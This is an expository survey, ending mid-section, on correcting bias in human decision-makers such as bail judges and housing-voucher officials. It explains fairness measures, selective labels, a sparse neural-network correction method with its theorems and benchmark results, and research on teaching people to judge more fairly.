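# Correcting bias in human decisions: models of how people decide, the decisions wanted of them, and ways to close the gap

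## When a person makes the decision: the setting and the kinds of bias

Research on correcting bias in human decisions looks for ways to make the decisions of judges, loan officers, caseworkers and recruiters fairer to different groups, while leaving those people the power to decide. It draws on machine learning, economics and psychology. The subject still matters where software is used, because in most public offices the software only advises. Judges, for example, still decide whom to release before trial, though over 60% of Americans live in places that use a risk assessment tool for pretrial decisions, according to a 2019 count cited in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025).

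Most work on fairness in machine learning tries to fix the software. *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019), the report of a Computing Community Consortium workshop at Harvard, points out that an algorithm's output is one of many inputs to a human decision, so fair output doesn't guarantee fair decisions unless the person follows it strictly. The alternative is to model how the person decides, specify what they would decide under a stated standard, and try to reduce the difference.

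### A housing agency and its vouchers

A housing agency decides which applicants receive vouchers that help pay the rent, and each applicant then either finds a home or does not. *Learning Representational Disparities* (Ravishankar, Shah and Neill, 2025) uses this example with the following notation. S is the applicant's group, with S=1 for the protected group, whose treatment is at issue, and S=0 for everyone else. X stands for all the other attributes on file, such as income or family size. H is the agency's decision, 1 for a voucher and 0 for a refusal. Y is the outcome, 1 if the applicant finds a home.

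The observed decision, H, is what the officials actually did. The desired decision is what they would do if they met a stated normative standard, and a correction is a stated change that turns the observed decisions into the desired ones. Someone has to supply the standard, since the agency's own rules may not contain one. Liu and colleagues describe research that found voucher priorities reflect a loose mix of values (old ideas of the deserving poor, local ties, health needs) and have no formal link to housing outcomes.

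Suppose the agency gives vouchers to 30% of protected applicants and 50% of others, and a voucher raises anyone's chance of finding a home by 60 percentage points. Suppose also that landlords are a little less willing to rent to protected applicants, which lowers their chance of finding a home by 6 points with or without a voucher. The decision gap, the difference in how often the groups receive the favourable decision, is 20 points. It produces a 12-point difference in how often the groups find a home (0.6 × 20). Landlords' reluctance adds 6 points, so the outcome gap is 18 points.

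Ravishankar and colleagues use the same arithmetic in their experiments. When a voucher helps both groups equally,

outcome gap = a·c + b

where a is the effect of the decision on the outcome, c is the decision gap, and b is the difference that remains between people from the two groups who received the same decision. The term b lumps together everything that happens after the decision, so it can include differences in income or health as well as landlords' prejudice.

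The two parts of the gap need different fixes. If the agency starts giving vouchers to both groups at the same rate, the 12 points disappear and the 6 points stay. To close the outcome gap with vouchers alone, it would have to give them to protected applicants 10 points more often than to others (0.6 × 10 = 6), which many people would consider unfair in itself. If landlords instead favoured the protected group, outcomes could be equal even though the agency was biased.

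A gap within the decision can have several causes. The CCC report separates taste-based discrimination, where an official dislikes dealing with a group, from statistical discrimination, where the official has no such dislike but treats group membership as a clue to something the file does not show. Better information about each applicant should reduce statistical discrimination but do little about dislike. An official can also be wrong about what group membership indicates. *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Yang, 2018) found that bail judges in Miami and Philadelphia were biased against Black defendants, and that inexperienced and part-time judges were much more biased. The paper's evidence on the cause, which it describes as only suggestive, points to inaccurate stereotypes that exaggerate the danger of releasing Black defendants. If so, the judges hold a false belief,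 which is probably easier to correct than a dislike.

### Measuring fairness between groups

Equal decision rates, or demographic parity, is the simplest measure. Both groups should receive the favourable decision equally often:

Pr(H=1 | S=1) = Pr(H=1 | S=0)

The left side of the formula is the probability of a favourable decision among members of the protected group. Replacing H with Y gives a condition that requires equal outcomes instead. Ravishankar and colleagues use this version and try to reduce the absolute difference between Pr(Y=1 | S=1) and Pr(Y=1 | S=0).

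Demographic parity does not consider who should have received the favourable decision. Measures that do consider this need a criterion for it, and bail provides a fairly clear one. Here, H=1 means that the judge releases the defendant before trial, and Y(1) is the outcome that would follow release, with Y(1)=1 if the defendant would return to court and commit no new crime. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, meaning that the judge releases the same share of defendants with Y(1)=1 in each group.

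Pr(H=1 | Y(1)=1, S=1) = Pr(H=1 | Y(1)=1, S=0)

Equal error rates, which the literature also calls equalized odds, make the same demand for defendants who would do badly:

Pr(H=1 | Y(1)=y, S=1) = Pr(H=1 | Y(1)=y, S=0), for y=0 and for y=1

A judge who meets this standard wrongly detains the same share of safe defendants in both groups, and wrongly releases the same share of risky defendants in both. A gold-standard label, which is a trusted judgement of what the right decision was, can sometimes replace Y(1), but such labels usually exist for few cases.

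These measures can conflict. Suppose 80% of one group and 60% of another would do well if released, and a judge with perfect foresight releases exactly those people. The judge makes no errors, so equal opportunity and equal error rates both hold, but the release rates differ by 20 percentage points. Another conflict arises without perfect foresight. *Man and Machine*, a review of research on judges and AI (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), explains that when groups reoffend at different rates, a model cannot in general have equal error rates and also have its predictions of reoffending come true equally often in each group. The CCC report adds that such impossibility results hold for any decision process, including one run entirely by people.

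A gap in percentage points means different things at different levels, because a rate of 95%, for example, cannot rise by ten points. Many models of yes-or-no decisions therefore use log-odds, or the logit, which for a probability p is ln(p/(1−p)). The agency's 30% voucher rate gives odds of 0.3/0.7, about 0.43, and log-odds of −0.85. A 50% rate has log-odds of 0, so adding 0.85 to the protected group's log-odds closes the decision gap. The same addition would raise a 95% rate only to about 98%.

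### Why a person is not a model

Engineers can make a model fairer by removing correlations with group membership from the training data, adding a fairness constraint during training, or correcting the model's results afterwards (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi). These methods all depend on engineers being able to alter the system at will.

Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers to reduce a loss function, a formula that scores its errors. An engineer who wants a smaller gap between groups can add a penalty for the gap to the formula and retrain the model. Nobody can adjust a judge this way, but people can offer a judge evidence, arguments or incentives, then measure whether and how the judge's decisions change.

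Correcting the results afterwards is also harder when a person decides, because an official gives only a yes or a no. A model gives each applicant a score, say 0.62, so an engineer can move the cut-off for one group until the rates match. To get something like a probability from officials' decisions, an analyst has to pool decisions on many applicants with similar files and, unless each official has decided a great many cases, combine decisions from different officials.

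Pooling several people's decisions into one model can mislead badly, because the model might describe none of them. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, studied 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. Similar cases received the same ruling 76% of the time when the same magistrate decided them, but only about 55% of the time when different magistrates did. One pair of magistrates disagreed in 94% of cases with defendants aged 24 or younger.

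The magistrates seem easier to model individually than as a group. Small decision trees, which are short chains of yes-or-no questions about things like age and pending cases, reproduced between 75% and 100% of each magistrate's rulings. These figures make the trees look somewhat better than they are, because the researchers had first set aside the rulings that no good tree could explain. The magistrates also refused a personal bond (release without paying cash up front) in 82.5% of all cases, so a rule that always refused would match many magistrates' rulings well. Still, a short rule does seem to capture much of what most of these magistrates do, and any method that begins by modelling the decision-maker depends on something like this being true.

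An auditor can also measure the effect of group membership on a model's decisions by running the model on thousands of invented applicants who differ only in S. A person has neither the time nor the patience to judge that many cases. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, stresses that nobody can replay a person's past decisions under new conditions either. Once a loan officer has decided a case with AI assistance, nobody can observe what the same officer would have decided without it. Experiments with written case descriptions recover some of this control, but they give participants a much tidier set of facts than a judge meets in court.

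Finally, a person may ignore advice. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot study in which randomly chosen caseworkers were given a tool that recommended employment programmes for jobseekers, and largely ignored it. If people ignored advice in every case, the gap would stay the same. But they may follow it in some cases and not in others, and this selective compliance can widen the gap if it differs by group, even when the advice is even-handed.

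### What the records leave out

Anyone who wants to correct a decision-maker must first learn from records of past decisions, and bail is a good example of how those records mislead.

Selective labels are outcomes that appear only for cases decided one way. A court finds out whether a defendant comes back, for example, only if the judge releases the defendant. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) named the problem and observed that the defendants with known outcomes are not a random sample of all defendants. An analyst can use bail records to test a proposal to detain more people but not, at least directly, a proposal to release more. D'Amour ran into the same limit as a graduate student, while advising a company on small loans. Repayment records showed whether a model was right to refuse loans that the loan officers had made, but there were no such records for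 loans that the model would have made and the officers had refused.

This also affects the fairness measures, because equal opportunity and equal error rates both depend on Y(1) for people the judge detained, and the records do not contain it. The problem is milder for the housing agency, which can follow up refused applicants to learn whether they found a home, but not whether a voucher would have changed the result.

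Private information is what the decision-maker sees but the data do not record. For example, two defendants may have the same age, charge and criminal history, but the judge may detain one because of a gang tattoo and release the other after he expresses remorse (both cues are Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's examples). The data would then show opposite rulings in cases that look identical.

In the Houston study, between 2% and 33% of rulings, depending on the magistrate, fitted none of the good decision trees. Manchanda and colleagues read the hearing records and other forms for a sample of these rulings. Every one involved a data-entry or form error, charges from outside the county, or a detail that the magistrate had referred to but the dataset lacked. This is evidence against the odd rulings being arbitrary, but a reason that a magistrate mentions may still be a poor one. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi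 similarly distinguish unrecorded facts that bear on the case from noise, such as the judge's fatigue, which also sways rulings. An analyst with only the court data cannot easily tell the two apart.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that private information makes the problem of selective labels worse. If the judge detained people because of real warning signs that X omits, released defendants with the same X will have better outcomes than the detained defendants would have had if released. Using the released defendants' outcomes to fill in the missing ones then makes a plan to release more people look safer than it is. Partial remedies exist, mostly where courts assign cases at random to judges who differ in leniency.

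An omitted payoff is a legitimate aim of the decision-maker that the analyst's measure of success leaves out. If the analyst counts only missed court dates, a judge who also cares about what weeks in jail do to a defendant may release someone the analyst would detain, even though they agree exactly on the risk. The Houston magistrates sometimes granted personal bonds to people with felony charges pending, reasoning that the pending case would ensure punishment if they offended again. An analyst who scored risk alone could easily mistake that for carelessness. The problem is smaller where the law narrows the judge's task. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mention a study of bail in New York, where judges are supposed to weigh only the risk that a defendant will not return to court.

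A judge who disagrees with a model has not necessarily made a mistake, because the researcher does not know how the judge weighs the harms of detention or what the judge learned from talking to the defendant. In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2022) proves the stronger result that any pattern of release decisions is consistent with a judge who predicts accurately if every recorded characteristic may affect the judge's aims, or if the missing outcomes could take any value. The researcher therefore has to add assumptions to find a mistake.

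Researchers disagree about what to change when people's decisions are biased. Ravishankar and colleagues would correct the decisions until both groups reach the good outcome equally often, and they use a small neural network to find the correction. Others try to teach people to judge more fairly. Some would rather change the process around the decision-maker than the person's judgement. Economists such as Rambachan look for mistaken predictions instead of gaps between groups, and would correct the mistakes wherever they occur.

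## Correcting decisions until outcomes are equal

A family that receives a housing voucher still has to find a landlord who will accept it, and many fail. *Housing Voucher Lease-Up Rates* (Ellen, O'Regan and Strochak, 2024) tracked about 85,000 new voucher recipients a year in 433 American metropolitan housing authorities between 2015 and 2019, and estimated that 61% leased a home within six months. A later count by the same researchers, summarised in the federal housing department's *New Research on Estimating Success Rates for the Housing Choice Voucher Program*, put the rate at about 65% up to 2020 and about 58% in 2021 and 2022. Black and Hispanic recipients were less likely than others in the same area to find a home within 60 days, a typical search window.

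An agency could therefore meet demographic parity by giving vouchers to every group at the same rate, and still leave some groups with fewer homes. This is the main argument for judging decisions by the outcomes that follow them, as Ravishankar and colleagues do. People apply for vouchers because they want somewhere to live. The agency cannot order landlords to treat everyone alike, but it can learn how landlords behave and allow for it when choosing whom to help. Equalising the decisions alone can even do harm. If the agency favours a group that landlords avoid, the two biases may cancel out, and an auditor who removes the agency's favouritism then creates a gap in homes.

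No official can learn a hundred revised weights, but one might follow an instruction about one or two things in the file. Ravishankar and colleagues therefore look for a correction with very few terms. They hope that nudges, which change how a choice is presented without removing any options, could bring officials' decisions closer to the corrected ones.

The size of the correction the agency needs depends on how it defines the outcome. The racial differences that Ellen and colleagues found at 60 days mostly even out by 180 days, so an agency that counted homes found within 60 days would have to favour the disadvantaged groups more than one that waited six months. The size also depends on who the applicants are. Khadduri, Walton and Solari (2021), in *How Well Do Housing Vouchers Work for Black Families Experiencing Homelessness?*, found that Black and white homeless families with priority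 access to vouchers leased homes at similarly high rates. An agency serving those families would need little correction.

The method is at an early stage. Ravishankar's website lists the article as a working paper, and the news page of Neill's laboratory at New York University, which has entries up to October 2025, mentions no follow-up.

### One network, two decision-makers

Ravishankar and colleagues assume that the observed decision-maker and the desired one read the same file but form different internal representations of it. The representational disparity is the part of the representation that only the desired decision-maker has. One four-layer neural network models both decision-makers. The first layer takes in the file (S and X), the second holds the internal representation in a few hidden nodes, the third gives the decision H, and the fourth gives the outcome Y.

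A hidden node multiplies each item in the file by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant. If the total is positive, the node passes it on; otherwise it passes on zero. Engineers call this rule a ReLU (rectified linear unit). Another weight then multiplies the node's output, and the product raises or lowers the log-odds of a favourable decision.

The two decision-makers share all the hidden nodes except one, which only the desired decision-maker uses. So for any applicant

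desired log-odds = observed log-odds + w · max(0, u·S + v·X + k)

Here u is the extra node's weight on group membership, v stands for its weights on everything else in the file, k is its constant, and w is the weight on its output in the decision. When all of these are zero, the two decision-makers agree about everyone. The nonzero values make up the correction, and a reader can see from them which attributes it uses and in which direction it changes decisions.

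Training minimises a weighted sum of four penalties. In the tests on real datasets, the weights were as follows:

- 0.99 for the outcome gap that the desired decisions would produce
- 0.01 for the size of the correction, which is the sum of the extra node's weights with their signs ignored
- 1,000 for errors in reproducing the observed decisions
- 1,000 for errors in predicting the outcome from the file and the decision

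The outcome gap is calculated by running the desired decisions through the outcome part of the network. If the desired decision-maker would give an applicant a voucher with probability 0.5, and the applicant would find a home 90% of the time with a voucher and 30% without, the applicant's chance of a home is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 60%. The gap is the difference between the groups' average chances.

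The size penalty makes the correction sparse. It penalizes each unit of weight equally, whichever attribute the weight is on, so training tends to drop any attribute that contributes little. Without the two large weights, the network could appear to shrink the gap by misdescribing the officials or the landlords.

Ravishankar and colleagues trained the network in stages. They picked the number of shared nodes by cross-validation, which means fitting the model on part of the data and checking it on the rest. They then fitted the shared nodes and the outcome part 100 times, kept the best fit and froze it. Finally, they trained the extra node, also 100 times.

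The outcome part is probably the least reliable. *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (2026) notes that the result of any decision nobody made has to be estimated. When the desired decision-maker gives a voucher to a family that the agency refused, the network estimates the result from similar families who received one. This estimate can be too high if officials used private information to pick families who were well prepared to search. Ravishankar and colleagues also assume that the link between decision and outcome stays fixed when the decisions change. A few more vouchers would hardly affect this link, but thousands more would change it by making families compete for the same flats.

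### The simplest case

Theorem 4.1 in the paper gives the best correction for a simplified problem. It assumes that officials decide based on group membership alone, that their decision rates differ between the two groups, and that the outcome depends only on the decision, which has some effect on it. It also assumes that reducing the outcome gap matters far more than keeping the correction small.

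Suppose again that the agency gives vouchers to 50% of other applicants and 30% of protected ones. The log-odds are 0 and −0.85, so the difference, which the paper calls δ, is −0.85. The extra node has to add 0.85 for protected applicants and nothing for anyone else. With k=0, its output is u for a protected applicant and zero for the rest, so the gap closes whenever

w · u = 0.85

Many pairs of weights satisfy this, and the size penalty selects one of them. For example, weights of 0.5 and 1.69 have the right product and add up to 2.19, but two weights of 0.92 have the same product and add up to only 1.84. This is the smallest possible sum, because two positive numbers with a fixed product have their smallest sum when they are equal. In general, each weight has size √|δ|, and the smallest penalty is 2√|δ|. The equal split makes no difference to the official, since only the product affects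 decisions.

The protected group's voucher rate rises to 50% and the other group's doesn't change. Cutting the other group's rate to 30% would also close the gap, but the node would then have to use its constant to affect people with S=0, and a weight on S to cancel the effect for people with S=1. That solution has a penalty of 2.60, so the method favours changing the rate of whichever group is coded 1. If an analyst had coded the majority as 1, it would favour taking vouchers away from the majority. Which group's rate changes depends on the analyst's coding, and the theorem doesn't show that raising one group's rate is fairer than lowering the other's.

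Training can also stop at the more expensive solution. The proof guarantees the cheaper one only if the starting weights have suitable signs.

The theorem assumes that the outcome depends only on the decision, so it leaves out the landlords' reluctance that motivates the method. Without that reluctance, equal outcomes and equal decisions are the same thing. The calculation is easy to extend to include the reluctance, though. In the earlier example, protected applicants needed a 10-point lead to offset it, so their rate must rise from 30% to 60%, which takes a shift of 1.25 on the log-odds scale instead of 0.85.

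Few people think in log-odds, so an official would need the correction expressed in terms of approvals. To raise the protected group's approval rate from 30% to 50%, the agency must approve two in every seven of the protected applicants it now refuses. The theorem can't determine which two, because in its setting the files contain nothing to distinguish these applicants from one another.

### Other attributes and weaker penalties

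Theorem 4.2 includes the rest of the file and allows several extra nodes. It assumes that the other attributes are unrelated to group membership, and that officials mark protected applicants down by the same amount of log-odds whatever else the file contains. The best correction then uses a single extra node, does not use X, and has the same two equal weights as before. Splitting the shift between nodes raises the total penalty, because the penalty grows with the square root of each node's shift. Two nodes that each supplied half of the 0.85 shift would have a total penalty of 2.60, against 1.84 for one node.

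The correction now multiplies every protected applicant's odds by 2.33, so someone with a 5% chance of a voucher rises to only about 11%. Applicants whose chances are near the middle gain the most, which seems sensible because officials might have decided their cases either way.

Ravishankar and colleagues tested this on 100,000 synthetic records in which the groups' decision rates corresponded to 60% and 30%. In every training run, the outcome gap fell to about 0.001, and only one of the two spare nodes kept non-negligible weights. The theorem does not guarantee that training will reach the best solution, but it did in all 100 runs.

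The assumption about X fails in real files, where income and family size usually differ between groups. A correction can then work through an attribute that is only correlated with group membership, and the result no longer holds.

In Theorem 4.3, the file again contains only S, and the size of the correction matters about as much as the gap. The network may then leave part of the gap in place. With weights of 0.9 on the gap and 0.1 on size, it would not correct the housing agency at all. Leaving the 12-point outcome gap that the agency's decisions cause carries a penalty of 0.9 × 0.12 = 0.108, while removing it carries a penalty of 0.1 × 1.84 = 0.184. With the weights of 0.99 and 0.01 from the main tests, the penalty is 0.119 for leaving the gap and only 0.018 for removing it.

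Under Theorem 4.3, the network can also shrink a gap by raising both groups towards 100% or lowering both towards zero, because the same difference in log-odds makes a smaller difference in percentage points near the ends of the scale. In one of the paper's examples, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the unprotected group starts at about 88% and the protected group at 0.03%. The solution with the lowest total penalty takes 4.9 off everyone's log-odds, which leaves the unprotected group at about 5% and the protected group at practically zero. The gap falls from 88 points to 5, but almost nobody gets a voucher. Raising the protected group to 88% instead would take a shift of 10, and the size penalty on that shift gives this solution a higher total penalty.

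Gaps this wide are rare, but bad starting weights can produce similar results. Ravishankar and colleagues trained the network on invented data in which 1% of one group and 60% of the other received the favourable decision. With one set of starting weights, the network lowered the favoured group's rate to about 6%. With another, it raised the 1% group's rate to about 97%, for a total penalty of 0.60, worse than the 0.54 for making no change. With a third, it changed nothing. They recommend running the training many times and keeping the result with the lowest penalty. This guards against the second result, but not against cases where pushing everyone to an extreme has the lowest penalty.

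### The method used for comparison

Ravishankar and colleagues compared their method with one that tries to make decisions independent of group membership. That method, from *Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013), replaces each person's file with a measure of how similar they are to several prototypes, which are invented typical people. An applicant might be 80% like one prototype and 20% like another, depending on how close the file is to each. If the first prototype has a 0.9 chance of approval and the second has 0.1, the applicant's predicted chance is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

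Their training also minimises a weighted sum of penalties:

L = A_z·L_z + A_x·L_x + A_y·L_y

L_z adds up the differences between the groups' average shares of each prototype. L_x measures how badly the prototypes reproduce the original file, and L_y measures how badly they predict the decision. If L_z reaches zero, both groups have the same average mix of prototypes and therefore the same average predicted approval rate, because each prediction is a weighted average of the prototypes' approval chances.

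Zemel and colleagues designed their method for a vendor rather than an official who needs advice. An impartial party would build the new descriptions, and the vendor could then use them for any classification without learning who belonged to which group. To test this, the researchers removed age from census records, built descriptions that hid gender, and predicted age from those descriptions. Accuracy fell by less than 7%, while the difference between predictions for men and women fell by more than 97%.

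Researchers still often compare other methods with this one, as in *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), but they now know more about its drawbacks. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) contains a proof that removing group information from such descriptions harms performance when new cases come from the same population as the training data. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) shows that removing all group information forces equal decision rates. If 50% of one group and 30% of another truly belong in the favourable class, then with equal decision rates the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 20 percentage points. In one of the paper's comparisons on census data, removing group information cut the gap in decision rates from 0.40 to 0.04 but raised the gap in error rates from 0.28 to 0.40.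 The paper also found that most well-known methods do not fully remove the information.

### Five cases on three datasets

The tests used the datasets from the 2013 paper. German Credit has 1,000 bank customers labelled as having good or bad credit, with age as the sensitive attribute. Adult has 45,222 census records that show whether a person earns over $50,000, with gender as the sensitive attribute. Heritage Health shows whether each of 184,308 patients spent any days in hospital in a year, and the groups are patients over and under 65.

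None of these datasets has a separate outcome that follows a decision, so Ravishankar and colleagues treated each dataset's label as the human decision H and simulated an outcome Y based on the formula from the housing example, |ac+b|. In Cases I to IV they set a, the effect of the decision, to 0.6 and varied b, the difference that arises afterwards. In Case V the outcome was the decision itself.

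In Adult, women received the favourable "decision" about 19 percentage points less often than men. The table shows the outcome gaps for this dataset. The starting gaps come from the formula, and the other columns are averages over ten training-test splits.

| Case | What happens after the decision | Starting gap | Ravishankar and colleagues | Zemel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Widens the gap | 0.217 | 0.070 | 0.120 |
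| II | Offsets half of it | 0.058 | 0.005 | 0.052 |
| III | Offsets all of it | 0 | 0.004 | 0.111 |
| IV | Reverses it | 0.058 | 0.005 | 0.167 |
| V | Nothing | 0.195 | 0.005 | 0.012 |

Cases III and IV give the best support for looking at outcomes. In Case III, men and women already did equally well, because the simulated world after the decision favoured women by just enough to offset the unequal decisions. The new method barely changed the decisions, while the older one equalised them and created an 11-point outcome gap. In Case IV, the older method nearly tripled an existing outcome gap.

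Results on the other datasets were similar. In Heritage Health, the new method left gaps of 0.003 or less in the first four cases, compared with 0.025 to 0.078 for the older one. In German Credit, it left a gap of about 0.02 in every case. Ravishankar and colleagues attribute this remaining gap to the dataset's small number of records, since the correction removed nearly all of the gap in the training data.

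Most of the advantage comes from the methods' different targets. A method that equalises decisions removes the ac part of the gap and leaves b, and the older method's remaining gaps are close to b in every dataset. In Case V, where both methods have the same target, the older one did slightly better on German Credit (0.015 against 0.024) and Heritage Health (0.002 against 0.003). So the tests show that targeting outcomes reduces outcome gaps, but not that this network is a better tool than others with the same target.

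Zemel and colleagues also pointed out that their framework can handle a quota, meaning a fixed difference between the groups' rates instead of equality. An analyst who knew a and b could set the quota to −b/a, the difference that equalises outcomes. The paper has no comparison with this quota, or with a simple rule that adds a constant to one group's log-odds until the outcomes match, though either would have been a harder test.

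Ravishankar and colleagues argue that newer methods related to the 2013 one would fall short in the same way because they also make decisions independent of group, but not all of them make decisions this way. Parikh and colleagues describe a version that removes group information only among people with the same true label, which leads to equal error rates but can leave groups with very different decision rates. This version also doesn't account for what happens after the decision, so there is no reason to expect it to close the outcome gap either.

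The 0.070 left in Case I for Adult may come from the design of the correction. Ravishankar and colleagues write that changing the decisions alone cannot offset all of the later disadvantage, but by their own formula it can, if women receive the favourable decision about 17 points more often than men. A single extra node can raise people's chances or lower them, but it cannot raise some people's and lower others', because its output is never negative and reaches the decision through one weight. If training leads the node to lower men's rate, even refusing every man would put women only about 11 points ahead, short of the 17 needed, because women's own rate is about 11%.

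The paper also reports how closely the desired decisions match the observed ones, and the new method scores higher in every test. In Case V on Adult, the match is 77%, compared with 65%. The figures for the other cases are hard to interpret. In Case III, the new method changed almost nothing on Adult, yet the reported match is only 59%. Those figures may measure agreement with the simulated outcomes rather than with the observed decisions.

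### What the corrections looked like

The correction gave the largest weight to the sensitive attribute itself in German Credit (age) and Heritage Health (being over 65). In Adult, it gave the largest weight to "relationship: husband".

In the data, 45% of husbands earned over $50,000, but only 9% of other men did, which is close to the figure for women. So the gap between men and women is largely a gap between husbands and everyone else. In one run of Case II, the correction took about 0.70 off husbands' log-odds, which lowers a 45% chance to about 29%. Men's overall rate would fall from about 31% to 21%, still 10 points above women's. That lead becomes a 6-point lead in outcomes (0.6 × 10), which cancels the advantage of about 6 points that the simulation gives women after the decision.

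This is awkward to turn into advice, because the instruction would be to judge husbands more strictly, which would apply only to men. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, McAuley and Chouldechova, 2018) distinguishes treatment disparity, where a procedure formally treats groups differently, from impact disparity, where results differ between groups even if nobody intended it. Deliberate treatment disparity can produce equal impact, and the corrections that use age work this way. The husband rule has a similar effect without naming gender. Ravishankar and colleagues leave to future work a version that, for legal reasons, avoids the sensitive attribute.

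A readable correction may also explain nothing. The weight on husbands shows where the smallest change would close the gap, but people's judgement may not have gone wrong there.

The method also doesn't settle which group's outcomes should change. In Case V on German Credit, the correction lowered the favoured group's chances in five of the ten data splits and raised the disadvantaged group's chances in the other five. On Adult, it lowered men's chances in nine of ten splits, by about 20 points on average, and left women's roughly unchanged. On Heritage Health, it lowered the over-65s' chances in all ten. An agency that ran the analysis on two different samples of its records could be advised to help more protected applicants the first time and fewer of the other applicants the second.

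Within a single run, the corrections were more uniform within each group than those of the older method, which raised some members of a group sharply and lowered others. In Case V, the older method's changes varied 6 to 65 times as much within each group, depending on the dataset. This uniformity helps if a person has to carry out the correction, since an official can follow "be somewhat more generous to this group" far more easily than hundreds of individual adjustments.

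The four penalties also place no limit on the number of favourable decisions. Suppose an agency has 1,000 applicants, 400 of them protected. It gives vouchers to 30% of the protected group and 50% of the rest, or 420 people in all. Raising the protected group's rate to 50% would take 80 more vouchers. If the agency has only 420, it could give vouchers to 42% of each group. That would require raising one group's rate and lowering the other's, which a single extra node cannot do.

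### Labels instead of decisions

The tests contain no human decision-makers. Adult records whether people earn more than $50,000, which is not a decision anyone made, so the network standing for the "observed decision-maker" is a model of who has a high income. In Heritage Health the "favourable decision" is a stay in hospital, so the correction means sending fewer older people to hospital. The outcome in German Credit is the closest to a decision that an official might make, but the dataset has only 1,000 records.

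The number of shared nodes that worked best (one for German Credit, four for Adult and eleven for Heritage Health) is therefore weak evidence of how many an agency's officials would need. Ravishankar and colleagues also fit a single model of a decision-maker to all the records, although an agency's officials may differ as widely as the Houston magistrates did. A correction for the average official could be wrong for most officials. For example, it could push an official who already treats both groups alike to favour one of them.

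The simulated outcomes also made the problem easier. A favourable decision helped everyone by the same 60 points, and the later disadvantage was the same for every member of a group. Real vouchers help some families much more than others, and Ellen and colleagues found that success with a voucher depends on local vacancy rates, the spread of rents and the age of the housing. A network can include these factors if the agency records them, but it must then estimate many more effects from the same number of cases.

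In the published work, no official has received one of these corrections. The table shows the reductions expected if officials followed every correction.

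## Teaching people to judge more fairly

An official who received one of these corrections would have to apply it in every case. Another approach is meant to change how officials judge people, so that their decisions remain fairer without further help. Yang, Yamashita and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Machine Guidance to Enhance Fair Decision Making in Biased People*, compare ordinary decision support, such as a risk score on a judge's screen, to training wheels that never come off. They want software to teach people until they can judge fairly on their own.

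A lasting change in judgement would help most where decision-makers can't use software, such as in a face-to-face interview. A teacher can also fit the lesson to each person, which matters when officials differ as much as the Houston magistrates did.

The drawback of teaching is that its effect has to last after the teaching ends, which is harder to show than an effect while advice is on the screen. Fairness is also awkward to teach because nobody can look up whether a particular applicant deserved a voucher. Yang and colleagues cite experiments in which people learned to classify birds and insects from examples that a machine had picked, but those animals have correct names.

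### Four steps to correcting a bias

Yang and colleagues base their work on the mental correction process, a four-step framework from the psychologists Wilson and Brekke. A housing official who is biased against some applicants must first become aware of the bias, then be motivated to correct it, know its direction and size, and finally be able to adjust the decisions by the right amount.

An official who skips the third step can easily make things worse. Suppose an official who approves 30% of protected applicants and 50% of others is told only "you are biased", and starts approving 70% of the protected group. The gap is still 20 percentage points, but it now favors the protected group.

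Most training covers only the first two steps. Yang and colleagues describe a programme at a large company that gave employees an Implicit Association Test (IAT), told them their results and taught them about gender stereotypes. An IAT measures how quickly people sort words into paired categories. Someone who sorts more slowly when "women" shares a key with "career" than when it shares one with "family" probably associates women more with family. The employees' attitudes improved, but they chose women as mentors or top employees no more often than before.

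Warnings also had mixed results in older research. *Overcoming Bias*, a blog post about Wilson and Brekke's 1994 article, quotes their survey of studies that warned people about a bias beforehand. Awareness removed the bias in only some of the studies.

### Referees who read about their bias

In May 2007, the *New York Times* reported on its front page that a study of National Basketball Association referees had found that players received more fouls when more of the referees were of the other race. Pope, Price and Wolfers (2018) used this publicity as a natural experiment in *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias*, comparing the seasons before and after it.

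The researchers could measure bias without knowing which fouls were real, by comparing how the foul rates of Black and white players changed with the racial make-up of the three-referee crew. Between 2003 and 2006, crews with no white referees called 5.13 fouls per 48 minutes on white players, while all-white crews called 4.67. The rate for Black players fell much less, from 4.40 to 4.23. If referees ignored race, the two rates should have moved together.

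After adjusting for differences between individual players and referees, Pope and colleagues estimated that a player received 0.230 more fouls per 48 minutes from a crew entirely of the other race than from one entirely of the player's own. The difference is about 5% of the usual number of fouls. In the four seasons after the publicity, the estimate was practically zero.

The evidence that publicity caused the change is weaker than those two figures make it seem. The drop of 0.230 has a standard error of 0.130, so the 95% confidence interval runs from a drop of about 0.48 to a slight rise. There is also no comparison league in which referees had the same bias but no publicity.

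It is also unclear whether the referees learned anything. The 2014 working paper favoured the explanation that individual referees became aware of their bias and changed how they made decisions. Its reasons were that the most biased referees had not left, mixed-race crews did not become steadily more common after 2007, and league administrators said they had changed neither training nor incentives. The published version is more cautious, adding that players may have adjusted to the news or that referees may have felt pressure from the league. It calls the result a new kind of Hawthorne effect, in which people behave differently because they are being watched. If scrutiny was the cause, the improvement might last only as long as the scrutiny does. It also might not carry over to housing officials, since few of them work in front of television cameras and newspapers rarely report on their decisions.

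### Teachers who saw their own test results

Teachers in Italian middle schools give immigrant pupils lower grades than native pupils with the same scores on blindly marked national tests. *Revealing Stereotypes* (Alesina, Carlana and colleagues, 2024) tested whether teachers would grade differently after learning about their own stereotypes. This is a better test than the basketball study because the researchers randomly assigned what each teacher learned and when.

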